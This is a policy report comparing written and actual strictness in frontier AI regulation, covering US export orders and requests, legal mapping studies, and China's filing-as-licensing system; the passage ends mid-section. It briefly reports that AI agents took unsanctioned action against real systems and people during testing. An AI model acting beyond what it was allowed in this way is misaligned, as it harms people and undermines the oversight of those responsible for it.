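# The gap between written and actual strictness in frontier AI regulation

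## What written and actual strictness mean

In June 2026, no US law required developers to get a licence before releasing an AI model. But that month Anthropic took two of its top models offline after an export control order, and OpenAI kept its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from general release at the Trump administration's request (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

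Governments regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly through published documents such as statutes and executive orders. Comparisons between countries usually begin with these documents, which are easy to find and quote. How officials act once a company has a model ready is harder to observe, and can be stricter or more lenient than the documents suggest.

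*Written strictness* is what the published rules require of developers: which companies they cover, what those companies must do, by when, and under what penalty. *Actual strictness* is how far the state's conduct constrains a developer, whether or not a published rule requires it. The *gap* is actual strictness minus written strictness. It is positive where practice is stricter than the text, as in the American cases above, and negative where practice is laxer, as when no authority enforces a binding duty.

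The subtraction is partly figurative, because strictness has no natural unit. Often the evidence can show only whether actual strictness is higher or lower than written strictness, and roughly by how much. The direction of the gap also doesn't determine whether the result is good. Officials who go beyond the text may stop a dangerous release or a harmless one, and a state can constrain developers heavily while barely changing the risk.

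### Law in books and law in action

The distinction is much older than AI. The American jurist Roscoe Pound drew it in his 1910 article "Law in Books and Law in Action". He began with Tom Sawyer and Huckleberry Finn, who want to free Jim by tunnelling under his cabin. Tom has read that prisoners dig with knives, so the boys use knives until their hands blister. Then Tom switches to a pickaxe but keeps calling it a knife. Pound thought lawyers did much the same when they kept an old rule on paper but followed a different one in practice.

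Decoux translates Pound's article into French in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, and repeats a colleague's remark that people now invoke it more for its title than for its content. The content also deserves attention, because practice in Pound's examples was sometimes harsher than the written law and sometimes more lenient. Textbooks of his day protected a detained suspect from questioning before trial, but police routinely used the "third degree", a harsh and sometimes brutal interrogation. Doctrine forbade spouses to collude in a divorce, but courts granted divorces that spouses had arranged between themselves. The example closest to AI regulation concerns employers. Juries held them liable for workers' injuries more often than the legal rules allowed, because jurors felt that industry should bear the cost of the harm it caused. Pound also mentioned statutes that legislators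 had passed to satisfy voters, without intending anyone to apply them.

In the interrogation example, Pound observed that police never used the third degree on a rich man suspected of an antitrust offence and instead followed the law as written. The gap between a rule's written and actual strictness can therefore differ from person to person, and by extension from company to company.

Pound was writing mainly about courts. From the late 1960s, sociologists of law produced many "gap studies", which compared many kinds of law with what people did under them. By the 1980s, critics objected that these scholars assumed that a law has a definite purpose and that they knew it. The objection applies to AI regulation, because the same government may want both caution and a lead over its rivals. It is weaker when the baseline is what a rule requires rather than what its drafters hoped to achieve, so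 this report defines written strictness by requirements.

Research on enforcement also broke the gap into steps. Between a rule and its effect, someone has to notice a breach, decide to pursue it and impose a sanction, and an authority may be good at one of these and poor at the next. But *Legality with a Vengeance* (2024), a content analysis of the *Law & Society Review* since 1966, found that since the 1970s scholars had concentrated on laws that regulate behaviour and had largely ignored laws through which the state hands out resources. A government that buys AI services can put pressure on a developer through its contracts, and a comparison of regulatory texts alone would miss this.

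### The parts of strictness

Strictness is easier to observe in pieces.

| Part | What the published rules show | What practice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The definition of who must comply | Which companies officials contact or pursue |
| Demands | The documents, tests and safeguards required | What officials ask for before they are satisfied |
| Timing | Deadlines for the developer and, sometimes, for the authority | Days between a submission and a release |
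| Power to block | Whether an authority may lawfully stop a release | Whether releases stop when officials object |
| Chance of detection | Duties to report, and powers to inspect | Whether officials have the staff and access to notice a breach |
| Penalty | The maximum fine or ban | The sanctions that authorities impose, including ones no rule mentions |

A regime can be strict in some respects and lax in others. It can have a long list of requirements and a very large maximum fine, but too few inspectors to find a breach. Officials in another regime may have almost no written requirements to enforce and still be able to delay a launch with a phone call. A single grade for "strictness" would rank both regimes near the middle, although a developer would experience them quite differently.

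The apparent gap also depends on which texts a survey covers. A power to block may sit in general legislation that was not written with AI in mind. The June order to Anthropic, for example, rested on export control law, so a survey limited to AI statutes would have missed that power. Part of the apparent positive gap in the United States therefore comes from reading too few rules.

### Filing, licensing, voluntary schemes and requests

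Four arrangements recur in this report, and they differ in what happens to a developer that goes ahead without official consent.

Under a *filing* duty, the developer gives the authorities information about a product but formally needs no approval. Under *licensing*, it may not release the product until the authorities approve it. The boundary depends on how officials apply the rule day to day. If they can leave a filing unaccepted for months and treat any product without an accepted filing as illegal, the filing duty works as a licensing requirement. Whether China's filing system works this way is disputed.

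A *voluntary scheme* is a published arrangement that a developer may join or ignore. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 began the process of creating one. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. However, a clause in the final text, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, says that nothing in its section authorises mandatory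 licensing or preclearance.

As written, the scheme requires nothing. Lawyers were already qualifying the word "voluntary" in June. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and points to its classified benchmarks and government-managed review window. Semafor described the reviews as "nominally voluntary". An observer would have to find out whether a developer who stayed out would suffer for it. Both remarks raise that question, but neither proves that the developer would.

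An *informal request* cites no binding legal duty, so any force it has is part of the gap between written and actual strictness. The White House made such a request to OpenAI, whereas the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a legal order. How close a request comes to licensing depends on details that are hard to establish from outside. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, relays a report of a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Approving each customer is effectively licensing, whereas giving feedback on a list could be only consultation.

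Critics have settled on the stronger reading. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describes an "informal" licensing regime, and others quoted by Roytburg and Nolan complain that it has no published criteria and no appeal. Statutory licensing normally provides both, so the comparison with licensing fails on these points. Anthropic made a similar criticism while complying with the order against it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it does so through a transparent statutory process. Such a process would close the gap by raising written strictness while keeping the power to block.

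### A simple model of penalties and delays

Fines and delays can be put on one scale if both are expressed in money. Let *p* be the chance that an authority sanctions a developer for breaking a rule, and *f* the penalty. A developer that ignores the rule expects to lose *p* × *f*. If compliance would remove that risk entirely, and the developer cares only about expected cost, then:

- the most worth spending on compliance = *p* × *f*
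- the cost of a delay = *d* × *v*

Here *d* is the number of days the release is delayed, and *v* is the value to the developer of each day on the market.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a statute sets a fine of $600 million and that a violator has a 1% chance of paying it. The fine's expected cost to the developer is then $6 million. Suppose also that officials, citing no rule, ask for a 13-day pause, and that each day of delay costs the developer $5 million. The pause costs $65 million, almost eleven times the expected cost of the fine. The chance of paying the fine would have to rise to about 11% for the two to be equal. At 1%, a delay of little more than a day costs as much as the fine is expected to. Even if the 13-day pause had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, its expected cost would be $6.5 million, slightly more than the fine's.

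The value of *p* is the share of breaches the authority notices multiplied by the share of those it punishes. If it notices one breach in ten and punishes one in ten of those, *p* is 1%. Hiring inspectors raises the share noticed, but that doesn't help if the authority is unwilling to act on what they find.

The same figures show why adding up the gap across parts is a mistake. The statute's penalty is $600 million on paper, assuming every violator pays, but $6 million in practice, a gap of minus $594 million. The text requires no wait, but in practice there is one, which costs $65 million, a gap of plus $65 million. The total is minus $529 million, which suggests a lax regime. But a developer that intended to obey the statute anyway would never have paid the fine, so for that company the regime is $65 million stricter than it looks on paper.

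Developers seem to reason about delay in roughly this way. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI defends the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which amounts to accepting a short restriction in the hope of avoiding a longer one.

The weakest term is probably *v*. If customers wait, a day of delay costs little more than the interest on the postponed revenue. If they sign with a competitor, the revenue may be lost for years. A limited release is different again because some customers are already paying.

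The model also leaves out at least three factors. First, a public sanction can damage a developer's reputation and cost it far more than *f* in lost customers and investment. Second, the government can retaliate. A developer that refuses an informal request breaks no rule, so its written penalty is zero, but the same government may be its customer or its opponent in another dispute. Semafor noted that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its AI. Outsiders cannot reliably estimate this kind of risk. Third, many companies obey a law because it is the law, without estimating *p*. A duty that nobody has ever enforced may still change what developers do, so a lack of fines is weak evidence that actual strictness is low.

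### Telling regulation from a developer's own caution

Actual strictness counts only constraints that come from the state. Developers also hold models back for their own reasons, and the result can look the same from outside. For example, Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026 and chose to give it only to a limited group of technology companies, according to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. Two months later, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a limited group of companies at the government's request.

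The important difference is between what the developer did and what it would have done without state involvement. In the invented example of the 13-day pause, the company might already have planned eight days of restricted access for its own testing. If those eight days fell within the pause, the state added five days, and its share of the cost is $25 million instead of $65 million. If the company had planned two weeks, the request would have added nothing, however firmly officials made it.

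Outsiders usually don't know what a company had planned to do. In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the limited release of GPT-5.6 to the government's request and to its own view that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use the model. It did not say how much of the delay each caused. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected severe restrictions. This suggests that the government was responsible for some of the severity, but it is unclear whether staggering the release was OpenAI's own idea or a guess at what officials would want.

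A developer may also do more than an order requires. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive to Anthropic covered foreign nationals and did not call for a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and said it had to do so to ensure compliance. The state is responsible for the whole shutdown if the company had no workable way to check its users' nationality; otherwise, part of the shutdown was Anthropic's own choice.

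The problem also arises for lax regimes. When a law requires developers to publish a safety policy and a company publishes one, the law may have caused it, or the company may have been publishing such policies for years. Compliance that requires no change in a company's behavior is weak evidence of how strict a regime is. The most useful evidence is a release plan or policy dated before the state acted, but companies have good commercial reasons to keep at least their release plans private.

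## What can be learned from published requirements

Researchers who compare AI regimes usually work from statutes, decrees and official guidelines, because these are mostly public while release plans are private. Reading these texts carefully can establish written strictness fairly precisely and can expose a loophole before anyone has used it, but it gives much less evidence about actual strictness.

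### From legal text to score

The simplest comparisons are inventories. Georgetown University's AGORA archive collects AI laws and related documents, and the OECD's AI Policy Navigator has profiles of 89 states. They help a reader find what a government has published. However, the OECD's tool and similar trackers often don't record which duties a document imposes, on whom, or with what legal force, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026). Counting laws also treats a statute that funds research the same as one that can be used to ban a model.

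To learn more from published requirements, researchers have to turn the documents into data. Schwab and colleagues did this for twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The sample leaves out the United States and China, but the method would be much the same for them.

The team first selected documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a sub-class such as generative AI) or contained rules aimed at risks specific to such systems. Documents other than national strategies also had to direct an identified actor to do something, which ruled out catalogues of good practice. By the cutoff of 30 July 2026, 101 documents had met these criteria.

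Next, the researchers divided the documents into provisions, normally one per section, and sorted these into four areas: assessing large-scale risks; testing models or checking claims about them; prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. Where a completed search of a jurisdiction found nothing in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish it from a jurisdiction that nobody had checked. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

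Each provision then received two labels for force. One gives the type of document: hard law, soft law (official guidance that creates no legally enforceable duty), a strategy, or a bill that has not passed. The other describes the wording, such as "must", "should" or "shall not". The two labels often don't match. Most of the 94 provisions worded as requirements are not in hard law.

The last step, combining the labels into a score, is the most arbitrary. Kenya's documents address all four areas, but none of them is binding. Peru has a binding criminal statute that prohibits certain uses, and nothing in the other three areas. A researcher who counts areas covered gives Kenya 4 and Peru 1. One who counts only binding coverage gives Kenya 0 and Peru 1. Suppose a third researcher awards one point for an area covered by a non-binding document and *w* points for an area covered by binding law:

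- Kenya = 4 × 1 = 4
- Peru = 1 × *w* = *w*

Peru ranks as stricter whenever *w* is greater than 4, and the researcher cannot determine *w* from either country's documents. Schwab and colleagues avoid the problem by not ranking the twenty on strictness.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a scoring method and applies it to China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU as a comparator. The method scores a government's whole portfolio of official instruments at a stated date, because a detailed voluntary framework and a binding statute may deal with the same problem. The criteria cover whether the portfolio addresses serious risks, whether the responsible institutions could carry out its commitments, how much of an AI system's life it covers, and how it protects affected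 people. Public benefit and innovation are assessed separately. For each sub-criterion, the scorer chooses from an ordered set of descriptions, cites the provision that supports the choice, and records the search and any missing evidence.

Their comparison suggests why a single prominent law is a poor basis for judging how strictly a jurisdiction regulates AI. The EU has a binding AI Act, but its operation depends on unfinished technical standards and on enforcement shared among several institutions. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but agencies, procurement rules and state laws all impose some requirements. Japan's AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies.

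Someone still has to decide what belongs in the portfolio. Prabhakar and colleagues list export controls, the basis of the June order to Anthropic, among the economic and political background conditions, which do not count towards the score. They also state that the framework assesses provisions on paper and does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

### Much activity, little binding law

In the twenty-jurisdiction mapping, only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are binding. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating models or verifying claims, of which six are in binding law. Of 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, only three include both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

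Counting documents can be very misleading, as the United Kingdom shows. Its 16 documents contain 44 provisions, more than those of any other country in the sample except Australia, which has 45 provisions. Twelve of the British provisions are binding, but they all come from two statutes on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests such models, has no statutory mandate and depends on developers' consent.

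Even a detailed codebook doesn't settle every classification. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed results list Article 30 of South Korea's AI framework act as such a duty. The act places duties on "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that deploy their models. Whether Article 30 qualifies may depend on how specifically a law has to single out developers.

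Other choices could also affect the results. The team built its categories partly from the EU AI Act, and acknowledges that this helps the EU look complete. Only one researcher searched each jurisdiction, so some apparent differences between countries may be differences between researchers, although outside experts reviewed the findings. A language model helped with 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked each one against the source. These choices seem unlikely to overturn a finding as lopsided as six binding provisions out of 136, but they matter more for close comparisons between two countries.

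### When guidance works like law

The dataset contains no hard law from Japan, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert's model case was government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security reasons. It named no supplier, but everyone understood which one the government had in mind. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI works partly this way. It creates no legally enforceable duty, but a company that wants to sell to the state has to meet its testing requirements.

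Chile's national consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. According to an expert on Chilean regulation, industry resisted at first, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. The United Arab Emirates central bank's 2026 guidance note is formally soft law, but an expert reviewer said that it operates as hard law because a financial institution that ignores it risks losing its licence.

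In this report's terms, all three are positive gaps. The explanation is most convincing in the Emirates, where the central bank has an obvious sanction and the companies deal with it regularly. Chile is harder to judge. Companies there may have labelled their chatbots because of the recommendation, because customers expected it, or because they had already built the label for another market. The evidence for each country is essentially the word of one or two experts who spoke on condition of anonymity.

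The cases concern suppliers, shops and financial institutions, and none involves a government holding back a frontier model either. The source of the pressure in the Japanese and Emirati cases may still apply to frontier AI. In those cases, the authority already controlled something the company needed. Governments likewise buy from frontier developers and control access to their own markets.

The coding could not have detected any of this, because the rules required researchers to classify a document by its formal status, not its practical effect. Schwab and colleagues therefore describe the gap between law and practice as a matter for fieldwork, which would have to establish whether authorities receive the reports that a rule requires, whether the reports lead to any action, and whether the pattern in these three countries is common. The team held interviews for only Canada, Chile and Japan.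 For the other seventeen jurisdictions, experts commented on written findings. If the paper mentions no gap in a jurisdiction such as Singapore, that is little evidence that practice there matches the written rules.

### What close reading can find

Reading the requirements works much better for finding gaps in coverage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what happens when a developer uses a model only internally. Such a model may write code, run experiments and help build its successor, often with fewer safeguards than a public version. Models can also do damage before release. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026, UK AISI and two frontier developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing.

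Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. The federal bill has the clearest loophole. It would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would bar those that don't comply from deploying their systems. But it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so a company that kept its model in-house could refuse the request without triggering the ban. Officials would also need to know about the company before they could make a request.

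Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU AI Act probably covers most models in operational use inside a company, although it applies to general-purpose models that a provider places "on the market", which seems to exclude in-house ones. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Elsewhere the Act defines putting into service to include a company's own use. Yet the Code of Practice requires a detailed report only when a developer places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

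The two state laws explicitly require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. Both also let the developer decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A company could adjust a model every day for a month, consider each change minor, and end up with a substantially different system without triggering a disclosure. Officials would get a summary of the risks at the end of the quarter, but not the underlying test data.

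Kwon and Casper drew these findings from published requirements, so any lawyer can check them. The findings show where officials lack a legal basis for acting, which is useful to know before anyone tries to enforce the rules. Officials might still not leave a developer alone in those cases, since nothing in the federal bill would stop one from phoning a company about a model it had never released. How strict a vague word such as "extensively" is in practice also depends on who applies it.

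### What the documents leave out

Some of the most important rules are secret. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence and national security because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents. When a researcher finds no rule in these areas, there may be none, or it may be unpublished. The exclusion was sensible for their sample, but for frontier AI it removes much of what an observer would want to know, including the unpublished framework that US officials use for testing models.

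Published documents show only part of an agency's capacity to enforce rules. A statute shows whether the agency has the power to inspect or fine, and a budget may show its funding. Schwab and colleagues recorded the powers of 144 public bodies, 48% of which have some enforcement power, but not whether those bodies have the people, money or technical skill to enforce. In the penalty model described earlier, the text of a rule gives the fine, *f*, but almost no information about *p*, the chance that a violator will pay it.

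Published requirements show where a rule depends on someone's judgment, but not how strict that judgment will be. Under the EU Code of Practice, for example, a developer must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety case no longer holds. Under the same wording, one official might accept the company's view that nothing important has changed, while another might ask for new tests after every update, which could add weeks to a release.

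Threats are the hardest to find in documents. An official who wants a developer to wait may hint at a contract or an unrelated investigation without mentioning a rule. The Japanese telecommunications case is a mild version, in which even the published guidance did not name the supplier the government was targeting.

### Building permits as a test

Economists have tested how well written rules predict what companies experience. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World: Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared two World Bank sources. For the *Doing Business* reports, experts, mainly lawyers, judges and notaries, estimated how long a procedure should take if a company followed the law. In the Enterprise Surveys, managers reported how long it had taken them. The sources overlapped on three procedures: getting an operating licence, getting a construction permit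 and importing goods. An earlier version, *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010), covered more than 100 countries.

The official figures were a poor guide to how long firms waited. LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), a summary of the paper, gives a median wait for construction permits of 177 days in *Doing Business* and 30 days, about a sixth as long, in firms' own reports.

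Firms in the same country reported very different waits for permits, and waits varied more within countries than between them. The fastest tenth of firms got their permits quickly whatever the country's rules, whereas waits for the slowest tenth differed greatly from country to country. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett concluded that strict regulations in weak states create room for deals instead of working as rules. In a deal, the outcome depends on who the company is. In *Deals versus Rules*, an account of this research on his website, Pritchett quotes a saying that people in several countries claim as their own: "For my friends, anything, for my enemies, the law". The police had shown similar favoritism a century earlier when they spared Pound's rich antitrust suspect the third degree.

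The 147 days may overstate the difference. *Doing Business* asked about one standard type of building, but managers reported on whatever they had built, which may often have been simpler. Firms that gave up waiting would not have reported a completed permit. Still, the same broad patterns appeared for operating licences and imports, so differences between buildings can't fully explain the gap.

Related studies support the general finding. Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett (2010) found that official measures in Africa were virtually uncorrelated with what firms reported, and that the gap grew as the formal burden increased. *Doing business in a deals world*, which Pritchett wrote with Kar, Roy and Sen, found that stricter rules went with less compliance in weak states and more compliance in capable ones. It treats an unusually fast permit as a sign of non-compliance, which is a rough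 measure because an efficient office can also issue permits quickly.

### From thousands of firms to a handful

The basic design can be applied to AI. It measures one quantity, the number of days a company has to wait, by asking two groups of people whose answers need not agree. An observer could compare the wait a rule implies with the wait a developer experienced, though the developer's wait is difficult to measure for its own reasons.

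The Enterprise Surveys' statistical methods would not work for frontier AI. The surveys collected 150 to 360 responses in smaller economies and 1,200 to 1,800 in larger ones, while a country may have five frontier developers or only one. The "slowest tenth" of five companies is not a meaningful group, and a single unusual release can distort the average. Anonymity would also be hard to protect. A manager of one construction firm among hundreds can admit to a favour without much risk, but officials could probably guess which AI developer had complained about them.

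The gap may also run in the opposite direction for frontier AI. In the permit data, weak states enforced demanding rules loosely, and firms got permits faster than the law implied. The United States has a capable state but almost no written federal requirements for releasing a model, so officials there are more likely to make a developer wait longer than the text requires. The permit results are therefore no reason to expect frontier developers to escape the rules.

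The idea of a deal is easier to apply to frontier AI. There are so few companies that senior officials can deal with each one individually, and the models differ enough to give officials reasons to do so. In June 2026, Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI received a request. An average of the two would describe neither company's experience. It is probably better to report each case separately, with the company's name and the kind of model, than to estimate one level of strictness for the country.

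### Why the text still matters

Anyone can check published rules, which gives them a large advantage over most evidence about practice. Schwab and colleagues store each provision's exact wording, in the original language and in English, beside its codes, so a sceptic can compare the two. Any careful reader of the paper can see the discrepancy over South Korea. But nobody outside the team can check in the same way what the anonymous Japanese expert said, or whether another expert would have disagreed.

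Text also binds people who took no part in any deal. A court can apply a statute to a developer and to the agency that regulates it, but it can do much less with a shared understanding that guidance must be obeyed. Such an understanding may also disappear when a minister or a chief executive leaves, whereas a statute remains until the legislature changes it. Even if today's officials never use a power, their successors can, so a developer planning several years ahead has reason to take it seriously.

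Even where deals are common, the written law affects their terms. Pritchett argues that laws and the bodies that enforce them together determine which deals are available. An official's request to delay a release carries more weight if the official could lawfully ban it, and a company with a right of appeal can more easily refuse.

How much protection a published requirement gives depends on its legal form. Executive orders are public and bind federal agencies, but a new president can withdraw them without a vote in Congress. Prabhakar and colleagues recount that Executive Order 14110, which had directed federal work on AI safety, lasted only until the administration changed in January 2025. A strictness score from December 2024 would have been accurate at the time but out of date for anyone planning a release in spring 2025.

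## China: whether filing a model amounts to licensing

China's written rules require a company that offers a chatbot to the public to file information about it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The rules call this "filing" and set the deadline after the launch. In practice, since 2023, companies have usually had to satisfy the CAC before launching a new model. Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy appear to disagree about whether this makes the system a licensing regime.

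### The written duty

Chinese authorities have long used filing systems (备案, *bei'an*) to keep records of things such as construction projects, published books and even the colour of cars (Matt Sheehan, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, 2024). Most of these systems collect only basic details, and officials explicitly distinguish them from licensing. Regulators require a licence for commercial websites, for example, but only a filing for noncommercial ones. They therefore probably chose the word "filing" in the AI rules deliberately.

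The CAC extended filing to algorithms in its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. The rules cover news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings and online shopping suggestions, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Article 24 applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly, those that can influence what many people think or move them to act together. A provider can launch such a service before filing, but within ten working days of the launch it must use an online system to submit its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication.

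Article 27 adds a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", but gives no date for it. According to Morrison Foerster, the CAC wrote those provisions in 2018 for forums, blogs, chat rooms and similar services.

The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services have the same two properties to complete a security assessment and to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. It creates no new procedure and sets no standard for passing. Read literally, it lets a company file for a new chatbot within ten working days after launch, the same deadline as for a new video feed.

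The CAC had proposed a tougher text in April 2023. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes two of the changes in the final version, which exempts research and development and any service that is not open to the public, and drops a requirement that providers fine-tune a model within three months to stop it from repeating banned content. The final version still imposes many duties about content but only a light requirement at the point of entry.

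### The second filing

The most detailed account of how officials applied Article 17 is Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), which examines whether the system was merely registration or was in effect licensing. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, read official documents and legal commentary in Chinese, then interviewed several lawyers from April to June 2024 who had guided AI companies through the process.

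The lawyers described a "dual registration system". Companies still completed the ordinary algorithm filing, which was fairly easy and largely a formality. For generative AI products open to the public, there was also a second and much harder filing. The full procedure for a typical chatbot ran like this:

1. The company completed the ordinary algorithm filing online.
2. The second filing began, usually (on most accounts) because the authorities asked for it.
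3. The company submitted a security self-assessment, its service agreement with users, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. It created test accounts so that the provincial CAC could question the model before the public could use it. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced this work to other organisations, but could not name them.
5. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the company fine-tuned the model and officials tested it again, sometimes over several rounds.
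6. Once the CAC was satisfied, the provincial office announced the filing, and the central CAC later added it to a national list.

Almost none of this appears in Article 17. Regulators did not use a separate name for the second filing. The only official hint Bit Wise found was that the CAC published accepted generative models in a different place from the ordinary algorithm registry. One of the lawyers explained, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

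Another lawyer pointed out that it was not really possible to fail. A company whose model did not pass adjusted it and tried again, and some companies could be stuck in this loop for a long time. The effect on a developer can still be severe. Suppose that each round of testing and retraining takes *r* days, and that the model has the same chance *q* of satisfying officials in every round:

- expected wait = *r* / *q*

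If each round of testing took 30 days and a model had a one in two chance of passing (both figures are invented), the expected wait would be 60 days. If officials became more demanding and the chance dropped to one in ten, the expected wait would be 300 days, without any refusal. The chance of passing, *q*, should rise as the company learns what officials object to, so 300 days is probably too high. But a lack of recorded refusals isn't evidence that officials let models through easily. Without a refusal, a company stuck in testing also has no decision to appeal.

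Bit Wise concluded that regulators had access to public-facing products before release and could keep them offline over content or other safety concerns. It suggested that companies might respond by selling to businesses instead of the public, or by launching abroad while they waited for the filing at home. Companies also seemed to stay in contact with the CAC after a launch, much as social media platforms do.

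The article's sources contradicted each other on several points. Some said companies started the second filing themselves, others that it always began with a request from the CAC. Some said provincial offices ran their own tests, others that they just forwarded the documents to Beijing. Bit Wise speculates that both could be true in different provinces. It was also unclear which products counted as public-facing, and industry insiders reported that officials sometimes included products meant only for business customers. Several people stressed that the procedure kept changing, so one company's experience might not match another's three months later.

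These contradictions concern details. The lawyers agreed on the main point, that officials tested public models before release and could demand changes. The study still has two limitations. Companies that expect an easy filing may not hire a specialist lawyer, so the lawyers may have seen unusually difficult cases. And Sheehan, one of the two scholars whose readings the article compares, gave feedback on a draft of the study, so it is not a fully independent check on his view.

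### What officials test

The CAC does not publish what happens in the live tests. All the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise expected content to be the main concern, and the technical standards suggest the same.

In October 2023 a Chinese standards body released a draft list of tests that a generative model would have to pass before filing. As Sheehan describes it, objectionable material had to make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and more than 90% of the model's answers to sensitive prompts, on topics such as ideology, politics, race and gender, had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how often a model could refuse to answer, so a company could not pass the political questions by having its chatbot decline all of them.

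The standards body issued the final version of the standard in February 2024. Morrison Foerster lists it among China's non-mandatory technical standards, so a company that ignored it would have broken no binding rule. But if officials used the standard as their checklist, that company would have had little chance of getting its filing accepted. In the Japanese and Emirati cases, too, companies treat guidance as law.

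China's rules deliberately prioritize political content. According to Asia Society, public-facing services are reviewed before launch, but no outside body has to check models beforehand for algorithmic discrimination, which the Interim Measures also prohibit. Providers audit themselves for that.

The tests offer only limited reassurance about catastrophic risk. A search for unlawful or harmful answers may catch a chatbot that gives out instructions for a weapon, but it would not measure how much the model could help a skilled attacker, or whether it would act against its operators' instructions when running as an agent. The draft's pass mark also suits political content better than weapons. A censor can tolerate an occasional unacceptable answer about politics, since the provider can block it once someone notices, but a single good answer about a weapon may be enough for an attacker. If a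 model gives an unacceptable answer to 10% of attempts at a dangerous request, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The Interim Measures also do not cover models that a company uses only internally, so a Chinese developer could train a very capable system and use it for its own research without going through the second filing. Kwon and Casper found American and European rules weak in the same area.

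The procedure could still become useful for these risks. Officials already have access to models before release and can withhold acceptance, so they might add tests for biology or cyberattacks without a new statute. It is less certain that they have the expertise. Sheehan relays a Wall Street Journal report of an early meeting with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at which CAC officials showed so little grasp of the technical details that the company's staff resorted to metaphors, though he adds that the regulators have developed since then. In September 2026 the standards committee that the CAC oversees released version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which sets out categories of risk and measures against them. But Morrison Foerster describes those measures as recommendations, so they will affect releases only if officials start to test for them.

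### Two readings of the same system

Bit Wise presented Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan as reaching essentially opposite conclusions. In the passages it quotes, Zhang reports that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices, while Sheehan reports that regulators treat filing as licensing. The full papers, both from early 2024, differ less than these passages suggest.

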